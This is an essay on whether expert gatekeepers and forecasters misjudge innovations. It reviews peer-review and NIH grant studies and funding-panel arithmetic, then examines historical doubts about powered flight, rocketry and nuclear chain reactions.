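None of the people who refused these ventures recorded a probability, so we cannot tell how confident they were. The cases of Carlson and Karikó come closest to an expert consensus, since many separate groups reached the same decision.

The number of other possible backers affects how we should read a long string of refusals. Suppose an inventor can approach twenty companies and each has an independent 10 percent chance of accepting. He has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, chance of at least one acceptance, although he should expect about nine in ten companies to refuse. With only one possible backer, his chance is 10 percent. Individual refusals can therefore be fairly harmless when there are many funders, but a bad invention with the same 10 percent chance at each company is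 also about 88 percent likely to find money.

### What three medical journals turned away

Finding out how often gatekeepers are wrong requires tracking everything they reject. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and counted how often other researchers later cited each one that was published.

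The three journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts and rejected 946, of which 757 appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). (That makes 819 published papers, while the study's abstract counts 808, a difference too small to matter here.) On average the editors chose well. The papers they accepted drew more citations than the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, and among the latter, those that had gone out to reviewers did better than those an editor had rejected without review.

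But the journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review. This often-repeated finding is far too weak to show that the editors were biased against outstanding work. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and the chance of missing all of them would have been roughly (757/819)¹⁴, or 33 percent.

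The result is evidence against the idea that the editors were good at spotting exceptional papers. If each of the fourteen top papers had had even a 20 percent chance of acceptance, the journals would have rejected all of them only about 4 percent of the time. So the editors could apparently tell decent papers from poor ones, but this did not help them much in identifying the very best.

The 12 rejections without review are also only slightly more than we would expect from the overall rate. Press accounts differ on how many of the 1,008 manuscripts were rejected this way, with Physics Today giving 722 and another report 772. Either figure is about three quarters of all submissions, which would be ten or eleven in a group of fourteen.

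Citation counts are an imperfect measure of whether rejecting a paper was a mistake. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, pointed out that a journal for practising doctors may sensibly reject an excellent paper on biotechnology. Papers that describe a widely used method also often receive more citations than papers that change how scientists think.

Comparing accepted with rejected papers is also difficult because appearing in a famous journal can itself attract citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* largely avoids this problem by comparing papers within the journal that eventually published them. Manuscripts that another journal had already rejected gained 40.3 percent as many citations as the median paper there. Rejected manuscripts fell short of the median at 93 percent of the journals, though a rejected paper is occasionally outstanding work that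 was overlooked.

### Do grant scores predict results?

Grant reviewers have a harder job than journal editors, since they judge research that nobody has done yet. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score that ranks it among the others the panel considered, and lower scores are better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's past publications, earlier grants, experience and institution.

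Projects that scored about 10 points worse had, on average, 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. The gap was wider for the most influential work, with 22 percent fewer papers among the 0.1 percent most cited of their year. We would expect the gap to shrink at the top if panels simply favoured safe projects over bold ones. The scores also contained information that was not in an applicant's CV.

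Li and Agha studied only funded grants, because applicants who get no money may produce less for that reason alone. They thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, but they could not test this directly. Among the roughly 1 percent of grants with scores worse than 50, which officials had presumably funded as exceptions, worse scores were associated with more citations. Perhaps the officials recognised some good projects that the panels had missed.

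*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited one had the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

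The two analyses are compatible. Fang and colleagues found that a one-point difference in score corresponded to about 9.6 citations, and a ten-point difference to about 96. But grants with the same score typically differed by several hundred citations. An average difference of 96 is easy to detect across more than 100,000 grants but helps little in choosing between two applications.

The panels had already eliminated most of the weak applications before these grants entered the data, so the 1 percent figure doesn't mean that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Similarly, height would predict little about who scores most in a professional basketball league, although it matters a great deal for getting into one. But the reanalysis does undermine the idea that a panel can accurately rank the good applications, which it has to do when money is short. Citations per grant may even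 overstate how well the scores predict impact, because better-scored grants also tended to receive larger budgets. When researchers instead counted highly cited papers per million dollars, they found no association with the scores.

### The penalty for novelty

The more specific complaint behind the Carlson and Karikó stories is that reviewers mark an idea down because it is new. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a real competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

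To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The experimenters then calculated the share of keyword pairs in each proposal that had never appeared together in the published literature. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by an estimated 2.67 points, or about one standard deviation. But a little novelty raised the scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

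This is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. The experimenters assigned evaluators at random, but they could not do the same with novelty, so they had to adjust for other differences between the proposals. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without any adjustment, the penalty was 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), too small to distinguish from zero. The case for a large penalty therefore depends on the adjustments being right. Boudreau and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, in which case the lower scores would be fair.

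Their other result is better supported, because it rests on the random assignment. Evaluators were harsher towards proposals closer to their own field. The most distant evaluators scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest ones. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain this, since the harshness increased steadily with closeness and did not jump for direct competitors. More likely, specialists see more of what could go wrong. The experiment cannot show whether they were too harsh or the outsiders too generous, because nobody observed how good the proposals really were.

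Later work has mostly found the same pattern in grant competitions. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews evidence that the European Research Council's selection process penalises high-risk research. It also describes a Swiss programme in which scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings and were less likely to win awards. It suggests that reviewers pay too much attention to feasibility and possible pitfalls, but showing this would require knowing how the refused projects would have turned out.

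*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment on the balance between novelty and feasibility in engineering, in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 solutions to a NASA challenge to design a robotic arm. The paper argues that a mix of expertise among evaluators helps an organisation recognise innovation. If closeness to a subject makes people harsher, a panel made up entirely of specialists may need some outsiders. Replacing all the specialists would be a mistake, because they are the ones who notice the real faults.

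### A panel that can fund one in ten

Even a panel with excellent judgement will refuse many projects that would have succeeded, because it runs out of money. Fang and colleagues note that funding agencies often fund as few as about 10 percent of applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a panel that can fund 100, and 200 of their projects would succeed if funded. A panel that predicted every outcome correctly would fund 100 of those 200 and still have to refuse the other 100.

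Suppose a skilled but fallible panel rates as strong 60 percent of the 200 projects that would succeed and 10 percent of the 800 that would fail. It then has 120 + 80 = 200 strong proposals. It can fund only half of them and cannot tell which would succeed, so it picks 100 at random.

| Panel | Winners funded | Winners refused | Failures funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 100 | 0 |
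| Skilled | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| Pure lottery | 20 | 180 | 80 |

The skilled panel funds three times as many winners as a lottery would, but it still rejects 140, or 70 percent of all winners. The budget alone would force 100 of those rejections, and misjudgement accounts for the other 40. The panel also funds 40 projects that fail, like Samuel Langley's aircraft, which the US government paid for.

Suppose you think a panel is equally likely to be skilled or to be drawing lots, and then you learn that it refused one particular winner. A skilled panel refuses a given winner 70 percent of the time and a lottery 90 percent of the time, so your probability that the panel was drawing lots should rise from 50 percent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent. The refusal is therefore very weak evidence, and you would learn more by picking a funded project at random and seeing whether it failed. Funded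 projects fail 80 percent of the time under a lottery and 40 percent of the time under a skilled panel, so a failure would raise the probability of a lottery from 50 percent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent.

In this example, doubling the budget would let the skilled panel fund all 200 of its strong proposals. It would then refuse 80 winners instead of 140, with no improvement in its judgement and no drop in its success rate. Some funders have instead considered a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would refuse. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) argues for spending the money on the proposals that just missed. In the example, these are exactly as good as the funded ones, so a golden ticket would do better only if the reviewer who used it knew something that the panel's ratings had missed.

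A refusal does the most damage when the applicant can't get funding elsewhere. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. If applicants gave up on 40 percent of the refused projects here, 56 of the 140 refused winners would never be tried. Nobody would count them as expert mistakes, because nobody would know they would have worked.

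## Powered flight and space travel

In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley, the astrophysicist who ran the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a flying machine that could carry a man. Two years earlier he had flown an unmanned steam-driven model for more than half a mile. On 7 October 1903 a catapult launched the full-sized machine, with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell straight into the river. A second attempt on 8 December also failed. Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and had paid for their own experiments, flew a powered aircraft near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their longest flight that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

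### Who doubted flight, and in what words

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin declined an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Baden Baden-Powell, a British officer who built man-carrying kites, was trying to revive the society, which had shrunk to three members, according to Engines of Our Ingenuity. In the longer extract on Quotewise, Kelvin says the kites interested him greatly but gives his lack of faith as his reason for not joining, without explaining why he lacked it.

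Kelvin went further in a 1902 newspaper interview, saying that "no balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful" (quoted in *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from EAA, an American association of aviation enthusiasts). This comes close to claiming impossibility, and it was rash even about balloons, since Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered an airship around the Eiffel Tower the year before. People also credit Kelvin with saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but the evidence for that is weaker. In *The Wright Flyer*, a message-board user called Mr. Miskatonic looked through the remarks on flight attributed to Kelvin and found that only the letter came with a source.

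Rear Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, wrote in 1901 that man was "no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago" when it came to a "commercial solution" for flight (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Unquote*, 2012). The first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida in January 1914 and lasted a few months, so Melville was right that commercial flight was not imminent, but wrong that nobody had made any progress towards it. The British automotive engineer William Worby Beaumont made a plainer mistake when he said in January 1900 that the present generation would not fly, less than four years before the Wrights did.

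The most famous forecast came from an anonymous editorial writer at *The New York Times*. In *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published two days after Langley's first failure, he supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. He multiplied both figures by a thousand, without giving a reason, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The number is at least partly a joke, and the editorial also makes fun of Manly's cork jacket. The writer was a journalist who claimed no knowledge of aeronautics, so the forecast is poor evidence about experts.

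The newspaper returned to the subject on 10 December, after the second failure, and advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on flying machines. Someone who knew that the Wrights were about to fly could still have given Langley this advice, because his machine had now failed twice and had no adequate means of steering. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) presents the advice as another blunder because the Wrights succeeded a week later.

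### Did the people who studied flight think it impossible?

Arthur C. Clarke wrote that scientists around 1900 were almost unanimous against flight. Scientific American's *Myths about the Wright Brothers* rejects the related idea that everyone "knew" it was impossible, and the record of people who had worked on the problem supports the magazine. *Chanute Experiments* recounts that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896, when he died in a crash. Its author, Octave Chanute, was an American civil engineer who built gliders and wrote a history of earlier attempts. In that history's *Conclusion*, he asked how those failures could help someone eventually succeed. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, was testing large kites, and Langley had his model.

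Fijnje, a retired Dutch engineer, reviewed all the work on flight up to about 1892 and expected the problem to be solved soon. His opinion is particularly useful because he was judging other people's work. By contrast, Maxim, the machine-gun inventor, recalled that when he began, people generally did not believe that a large machine could raise itself from the ground. His enormous steam-driven aircraft briefly lifted off its rails in 1894.

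Nobody polled scientists or engineers at the time, so we can't say what most of them thought. The surviving statements suggest widespread disbelief among people who had not worked on flight and a good deal of confidence among those who had, so the Wrights did not overturn a consensus of specialists.

But the specialists' confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think a problem is hopeless seldom work on it for ten years. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines would also have said that their machines could work. In 1901, the results were a better guide than anyone's opinion. Lilienthal had shown that wings could carry a man, and Langley had shown that an engine could keep a winged machine in the air. Nobody had yet combined the two, but inventors of perpetual-motion machines had no comparable results.

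### What Wilbur Wright told his brother

Wilbur Wright was one doubter who clearly knew the subject. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces his often-cited remark that men would not fly for fifty years to a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. He said he had told Orville this in 1901, and that the experience had put him off predictions ever since.

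The report therefore comes from Wilbur himself, who told it as a joke at his own expense in an acceptance speech seven years after the event. He had good reason to choose the most striking version. The other figure, a thousand years, appears in Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers, which Orville authorised. Wilbur probably did say something gloomy in 1901, but the exact number is unreliable.

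He had good reason to be gloomy, because the brothers had just spent a summer testing a glider that lifted much less than they had calculated. But they didn't act as if success was fifty years away. That autumn they built a wind tunnel in their workshop and used it to measure the lift of different wing shapes. They went back to Kitty Hawk in August 1902 with a new glider, as James Tobin describes in the book excerpted in Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly!*.

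The Wright brothers' 1902 glider sometimes slid sideways into a spin. One night in October, Orville realised that the fixed vertical tail was making this worse. The brothers made the tail movable and connected it to the cables that twisted the wings, so that one movement of the pilot's hips controlled both. In a few days that month they made hundreds of glides, the longest of which covered 622 feet.

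A better record of the Wrights' expectations comes from November 1903, about five weeks before they flew. Chanute visited the camp and asked about the engine. Engineers usually assumed a machine would lose about 20 percent of its engine's power, but the Wrights had allowed for only 5. Orville wrote home that they were now "quite in doubt" whether the engine could pull the aircraft at all, and Tobin says the brothers put their chances at no better than even.

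Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark shows that a well-informed person can feel that success is very far off two years before achieving it. It does not show that he would have defended the figure the next morning or published it, and an estimate voiced in a moment of discouragement should not be scored as a forecast.

### Newcomb's law of size

Simon Newcomb, the leading American astronomer of his day, made by far the most serious argument against flight. He published it in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and again in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's first failure. He combined the two articles in a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

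Newcomb asked his readers to imagine two flying machines of exactly the same design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger one has four times the wing surface but eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight. Each square foot of its wing must hold up twice as much. In general, if a machine grows by a factor *L* in every dimension, then

weight ∝ *L*³, wing area ∝ *L*², and weight per unit of wing area ∝ *L*.

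He illustrated this by imagining a tiny machine, built by a watchmaker, that could fly round a room carrying a button. A copy twice as large might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. After enough enlargements, the machine could not lift even its own weight. A newspaper digest of the 1903 article, *The Prospects for Flying*, included the example.

The law is correct, and engineers still use it, but lift also depends on speed. The lift on a given wing at a given angle rises with the square of the speed, so a machine whose wings carry twice the load per square foot can stay up by flying about 1.41 (√2) times as fast.

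| Scale of the copy | Weight | Wing area | Weight per unit of wing | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 512 | 64 | 8 | 2.83 |

The power needed grows roughly with weight times speed. The double-sized copy weighs 8 times as much and must fly about 1.41 times as fast, so it needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb reckoned that its engine would provide between four and eight times as much. He was therefore right that an exact copy gets worse as it gets bigger. But the law only compares one size with another. To conclude that no machine could carry a man, he also needed to know the size at which flight becomes impossible, and he never calculated it.

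In the 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. The available evidence suggested a far higher weight limit, since Langley's steam-driven model, which weighed about 25 pounds, had flown half a mile five years earlier.

Newcomb knew that speed helps a wing carry weight. He wrote that a flat plane ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second, and then asked how the pilot would stop without falling. The problem was real for the machine he had in mind, which had a small flat wing set almost level. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft had about 510 square feet of curved wing and flew at about 45 feet per second through the air. Lilienthal had landed his gliders some two thousand times before Newcomb said that nobody had worked out, even on paper,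 how to land.

Newcomb wrongly assumed that a larger machine must be a copy of a smaller one. Bell pointed this out at the time, and Newcomb conceded that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". He agreed that if a watchmaker could make a machine that carried a button, ten thousand of them might carry a man, but he asked how anyone would combine their forces. He still concluded that no possible combination of known materials, known machinery and known forms of force could carry men long distances through the air, and he considered this as thoroughly demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

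Newcomb's own figures show that the Wrights did not need a new material. In 1901 he wrote that a man might fly if there were a metal so light that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick weighed no more than a ton, yet was as stiff as a board. That is about 2.5 kilograms per square metre. The Wrights' 1902 glider weighed 51 kilograms and its two wings had a total area of about 30 square metres, so the entire glider weighed about 1.7 kilograms per square metre. The brothers made it from spruce, cotton muslin, cord and wire, and stiffened it by bracing the upper and lower wings together, as in a truss bridge. Newcomb's sheet was also more than eight times the wing area their powered machine needed, and smaller wings are easier to stiffen.

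The Wrights also did not need a new force. Newcomb was thinking of steam engines and electric batteries, but the Wrights sketched a simple four-cylinder petrol engine, and their mechanic Charlie Taylor built it in six weeks. They needed at least 8 horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, and Taylor's produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds.

Langley's machine fits Newcomb's law better. It was largely an enlarged version of his successful model, and historians usually give its weak structure as one reason it failed. But it also suffered from problems with control in the air, the hardest problem left in 1901. Tobin says that Langley concentrated on a light, powerful engine, while the Wrights thought the main difficulty was balance and steering. Newcomb barely discussed control and devoted most of his argument to lift, weight and landing.

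Newcomb was a better forecaster than his reputation suggests. He thought an airship was more promising than an aeroplane, and suggested one 200 feet across and at least 800 feet long. The *Hindenburg*, which carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 135 feet across and 804 feet long. He also allowed that undiscovered forces might let people fly between continents faster than a bird. Today in Science History quotes the 1903 article as calling this "quite likely", but in the 1906 book he called it only "not impossible".

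By the time the book appeared, Wilbur had made a 24-mile flight, in October 1905. Chanute (1904) had already reported that the Wrights seemed to have produced a successful flying machine. But much of the public did not believe it, and *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of their reaction, partly blames Newcomb. People who thought a great scientist had proved that men couldn't fly saw little reason to believe two bicycle makers who had not been to college.

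### Bickerton's ten-to-one shortfall

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who had taught Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, calculated that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon. His reasoning, which Clarke reproduces in *Profiles of the Future*, was that an object needs a speed of about 7 miles (11.2 kilometres) per second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram has about 15,000 calories of kinetic energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He argued that even with nothing else to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

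Both figures are roughly right, and no ordinary chemical fuel releases enough energy to lift all of its own mass away from the Earth. Kerosene burned with oxygen releases about 2,300 calories per gram of mixture, and hydrogen burned with oxygen releases somewhat over 3,000.

Bickerton wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape the Earth along with the payload. A rocket burns most of its fuel early in the flight and leaves the exhaust behind, so the energy from many grams of fuel can go into one gram of payload. On energy alone, ten grams of nitroglycerine per gram of payload would be enough. A rocket needs more than that because the exhaust carries off much of the energy, and the rocket equation gives the amount required.

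Suppose a rocket of mass *m* throws a small mass *dm* backwards at speed *u*. To balance the momentum, the rest of the rocket gains a speed of *u* × *dm*/*m*. Adding up these gains as the mass falls from *m*₀ at the start to *m*₁ when the fuel has run out gives

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where Δ*v* is the total gain in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published this equation in 1903.

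If all of Bickerton's 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, it would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. Allow for some waste and take 3. The mass ratio needed to reach 11.2 kilometres per second is then

*m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(11.2/3) ≈ 42.

For every tonne that escapes, the rocket must start with 42 tonnes, of which 41 are fuel. At 1,500 calories per gram, that fuel contains about 61,500 calories per gram of payload, four times what Bickerton said each gram needed to escape.

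A ratio of 42 is still a serious engineering problem. The final tonne includes the engines and empty tanks, and air resistance and gravity during the climb push the required ratio higher. Engineers solve this by building the rocket in stages and dropping each one when it is empty. Three stages that each add a third of the speed need a ratio of only about 3.5 each, since 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 is about 42. The true total is larger because the lower stages also have to lift the tanks that are discarded later, but no single stage has to be almost entirely fuel.

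In the chapter reprinted by Fabius Maximus, Clarke complains that scientists went on mocking space travel years, and often decades, after Tsiolkovsky, the American Robert Goddard and the German-speaking physicist Hermann Oberth had worked out its principles. Bickerton is a good example. By 1926 the equation that answered his objection had been in print for 23 years, although the original was in Russian and few people in Britain could have read it. But Goddard had covered the same ground in English in a paper the Smithsonian published in 1919.

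### Goddard's editorial and Woolley's "bilge"

Goddard's paper was mainly about sending instruments into the upper atmosphere, but he added that a large enough rocket could reach the Moon and set off a flash visible from Earth. On 13 January 1920, *The New York Times* argued in an editorial that such a rocket could not work outside the atmosphere because it would have nothing to push against. The writer also said that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge taught daily in high schools.

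This was a mistake in elementary physics. A rocket moves forward by pushing its exhaust backwards, and the rocket equation contains no term for the surrounding air. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber and measured their thrust. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Like the paper's editorials about Langley, this one was by an anonymous journalist, and any competent physicist could have corrected the mistake.

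The astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed Cleator's book in *Nature* in 1936 and called the idea of sending rockets into space essentially impracticable, a technical judgement that was wrong. Reporters asked him about space travel when he arrived in London from Australia in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, and he called it "utter bilge", 21 months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

People usually quote Richard Woolley's "utter bilge" as if he had again called space travel impossible. According to *Time*, he went on to say that he did not think anybody would ever put up enough money for it, and that astronomers would learn more about the universe if the same money went to better equipment on the ground. In another account, he said that putting a man on the Moon would cost as much as a major war. So by 1956 he was predicting that nobody would fund space travel, and objecting to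 the expense.

He was about right on the cost. The Apollo programme cost the United States about $25 billion, compared with about $30 billion for the Korean War. He was wrong to think that nobody would pay, because he did not foresee that two governments would compete for prestige in space. He may have been right, at least about the Moon landings, that the same money would have bought more astronomy on the ground. An engineer could have accepted all of these arguments and still known that the rocket would work.

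### One design or every design

Newcomb and Bickerton each did a sound calculation about one design and wrongly applied the result to all designs. Newcomb showed that an enlarged copy of a small flying machine flies worse than the original. Bickerton showed that an explosive cannot lift its own entire mass away from the Earth. Neither result rules out a braced biplane or a rocket that leaves its exhaust behind.

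To prove that something is impossible, you have to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of, whereas one working design is enough to prove it possible. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar point about AI, where researchers can also try many routes.

Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, the ancient problem of using a ruler and compass to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years before proving it impossible, and he suggested that flight might be impossible too. But his law of size doesn't rule out flight in the same way, because it applies only to machines of the same shape, whereas the mathematical proof covers every possible ruler-and-compass construction.

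Newcomb's and Bickerton's calculations were still useful, because each identified a problem that a successful design had to avoid. Newcomb's implied that an engineer should not simply enlarge a working model, which is advice that might have helped Langley. Bickerton's implied that a Moon rocket must consist almost entirely of fuel and must get rid of it on the way. Both men had good grounds for rejecting the obvious design, but they stopped there instead of looking for another.

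Some claims of impossibility do cover a much wider range of designs. In the chapter on flying machines, Newcomb also dismissed a proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, saying that no known substance could withstand the pressure. Changing the size does not help, because the weight of the shell and the weight of the air it displaces grow in the same proportion. A solid steel sphere thin enough to float would buckle at less than 1 percent of atmospheric pressure. Engineers have since proposed shells with a honeycomb core, which the calculation for a solid sphere does not cover, but more than a century after Newcomb's claim, nobody has flown one.

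## Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that hopes of getting power from the atom were "moonshine". Like Newcomb, he had good reasons for rejecting the method he knew. A little over nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used a different method to release nuclear energy.

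| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 1933 | Rutherford gives his "moonshine" speech |
| September or October 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction |
| 22 December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann report the result that physicists soon explain as the splitting of uranium |
| About the end of January 1939 | Fermi puts the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent |
| 3 March 1939 | Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from splitting uranium |
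| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first controlled chain reaction |

### Why particle beams lose energy

In 1933 physicists split nuclei by firing charged particles at them, usually protons or alpha particles (helium nuclei). Both are positively charged, like the target nucleus, so it repels them. The nucleus is also tiny compared with the atom around it. Nearly all the particles miss and lose their energy heating the target.

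Rutherford's colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium with protons in 1932. A proton with half a million electronvolts of energy (a unit used for single particles) can break a lithium nucleus into two alpha particles, which fly apart with a total of about 17 million electronvolts. But if only one proton in a hundred million hits a nucleus, a round number close to the early results, the beam uses 100 million × 0.5 million = 50 trillion electronvolts to release 17 million, about one three-millionth of the energy put in. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a physics blog's account of the speech, compares this to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as engine fuel.

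Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. But to obtain free neutrons, physicists had to fire alpha particles at a metal such as beryllium, and most of those particles missed the nuclei. Using neutrons would only have moved the energy loss to an earlier step.

Szilard's idea was to find an element that gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, so that only the first neutron would have to come from outside. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split then leads, on average, to *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th generation. If *k* is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten splits in total. If *k* is 2, there are about a thousand splits in the tenth generation and a million in the twentieth, as the physicist Edward Teller explains in an interview for Web of Stories. A kilogram of uranium contains about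 2.5 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so roughly eighty doublings would split them all if the metal held together that long.

A uranium nucleus releases about 2.5 neutrons on average when it splits, so at least 40 percent of them must split another nucleus to keep a chain reaction going. The rest can escape through the surface or be absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The rule that Newcomb used against large flying machines helps here, because a larger lump has less surface relative to its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the mass above which the reaction can sustain itself.

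### Five years without the right element

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany soon after Hitler took power. In *Reminiscences*, edited from tapes he made around 1960, Szilard (1968) recalled reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and pondering it as he walked through London. The idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed Southampton Row at a traffic light.

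Many retellings date Szilard's idea to the morning after the speech. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, puts it on Tuesday 12 September. The BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October, about two weeks after the report in *The Times*. Szilard gave no date. The exact day matters little, because he had only thought of what a suitable element would do and did not know whether one existed.

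Leo Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, which seemed unstable because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in March 1934 and later assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. The leading British physicists thought Szilard's scheme was unworkable. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering.

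Szilard had worked on the chain reaction the longest and most wanted it to be possible, but he eventually agreed with them. After experiments on another candidate, indium, also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, by the physicist Herbert Anderson, dates Hahn and Strassmann's discovery in Berlin to the next day. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

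### What did Rutherford mean?

Rutherford's remark survives in several versions, not all with the same meaning. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, paraphrases him as warning people who looked for sources of power in atomic transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The warning comes immediately after a passage on particle beams. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, went further and stated that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

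According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to what physicists then knew. If so, he was right. But *Reminiscences* quotes a 1939 biography in which he says of controlling atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." That forecast covers every method, and it was wrong, because Britain opened a nuclear power station at Calder Hall in 1956, 23 years after the speech. Still, "not likely ever" is weaker than a claim of impossibility.

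Invention & Technology names Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Millikan and Isidor Rabi as physicists who agreed with Rutherford. Nobody polled physicists, but experts seem to have been closer to a consensus against nuclear energy than against flight.

The historian John Jenkin questioned in 2011 whether Rutherford believed what he said. *Advent calendar 23* reports Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew more than the speech suggests, and may have been more guarded in public than in private. Some evidence supports this. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared someone might release the energy of the nucleus before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. The British defence official Maurice Hankey also recalled Rutherford telling him privately that nuclear research might one day matter for the country's defence.

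Neither piece of evidence shows that Rutherford was insincere in Leicester. People can worry about an outcome they think unlikely, especially if it would be a catastrophe. If he did play down the prospect on purpose, his speech is weak evidence of how well experts can forecast. It would still be a reason for caution about experts' public statements, because his audience could not have known he was holding something back.

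### Fermi's ten percent

When news of fission reached America in January 1939, nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released any neutrons. There was good reason to think it might, because heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. A nucleus of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, has 144 neutrons after absorbing one. If it splits into barium and krypton, the heaviest stable forms of those elements hold only 132 neutrons between them, which leaves 12 too many. But the fragments could instead get rid of the surplus slowly, by turning neutrons into protons through radioactive decay, and then there would be no chain reaction.

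Fermi himself, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, raised the possibility of neutron emission at a conference in Washington on 26 January. Anderson writes that Fermi called him to his office three days later and set out the experiments they should do immediately.

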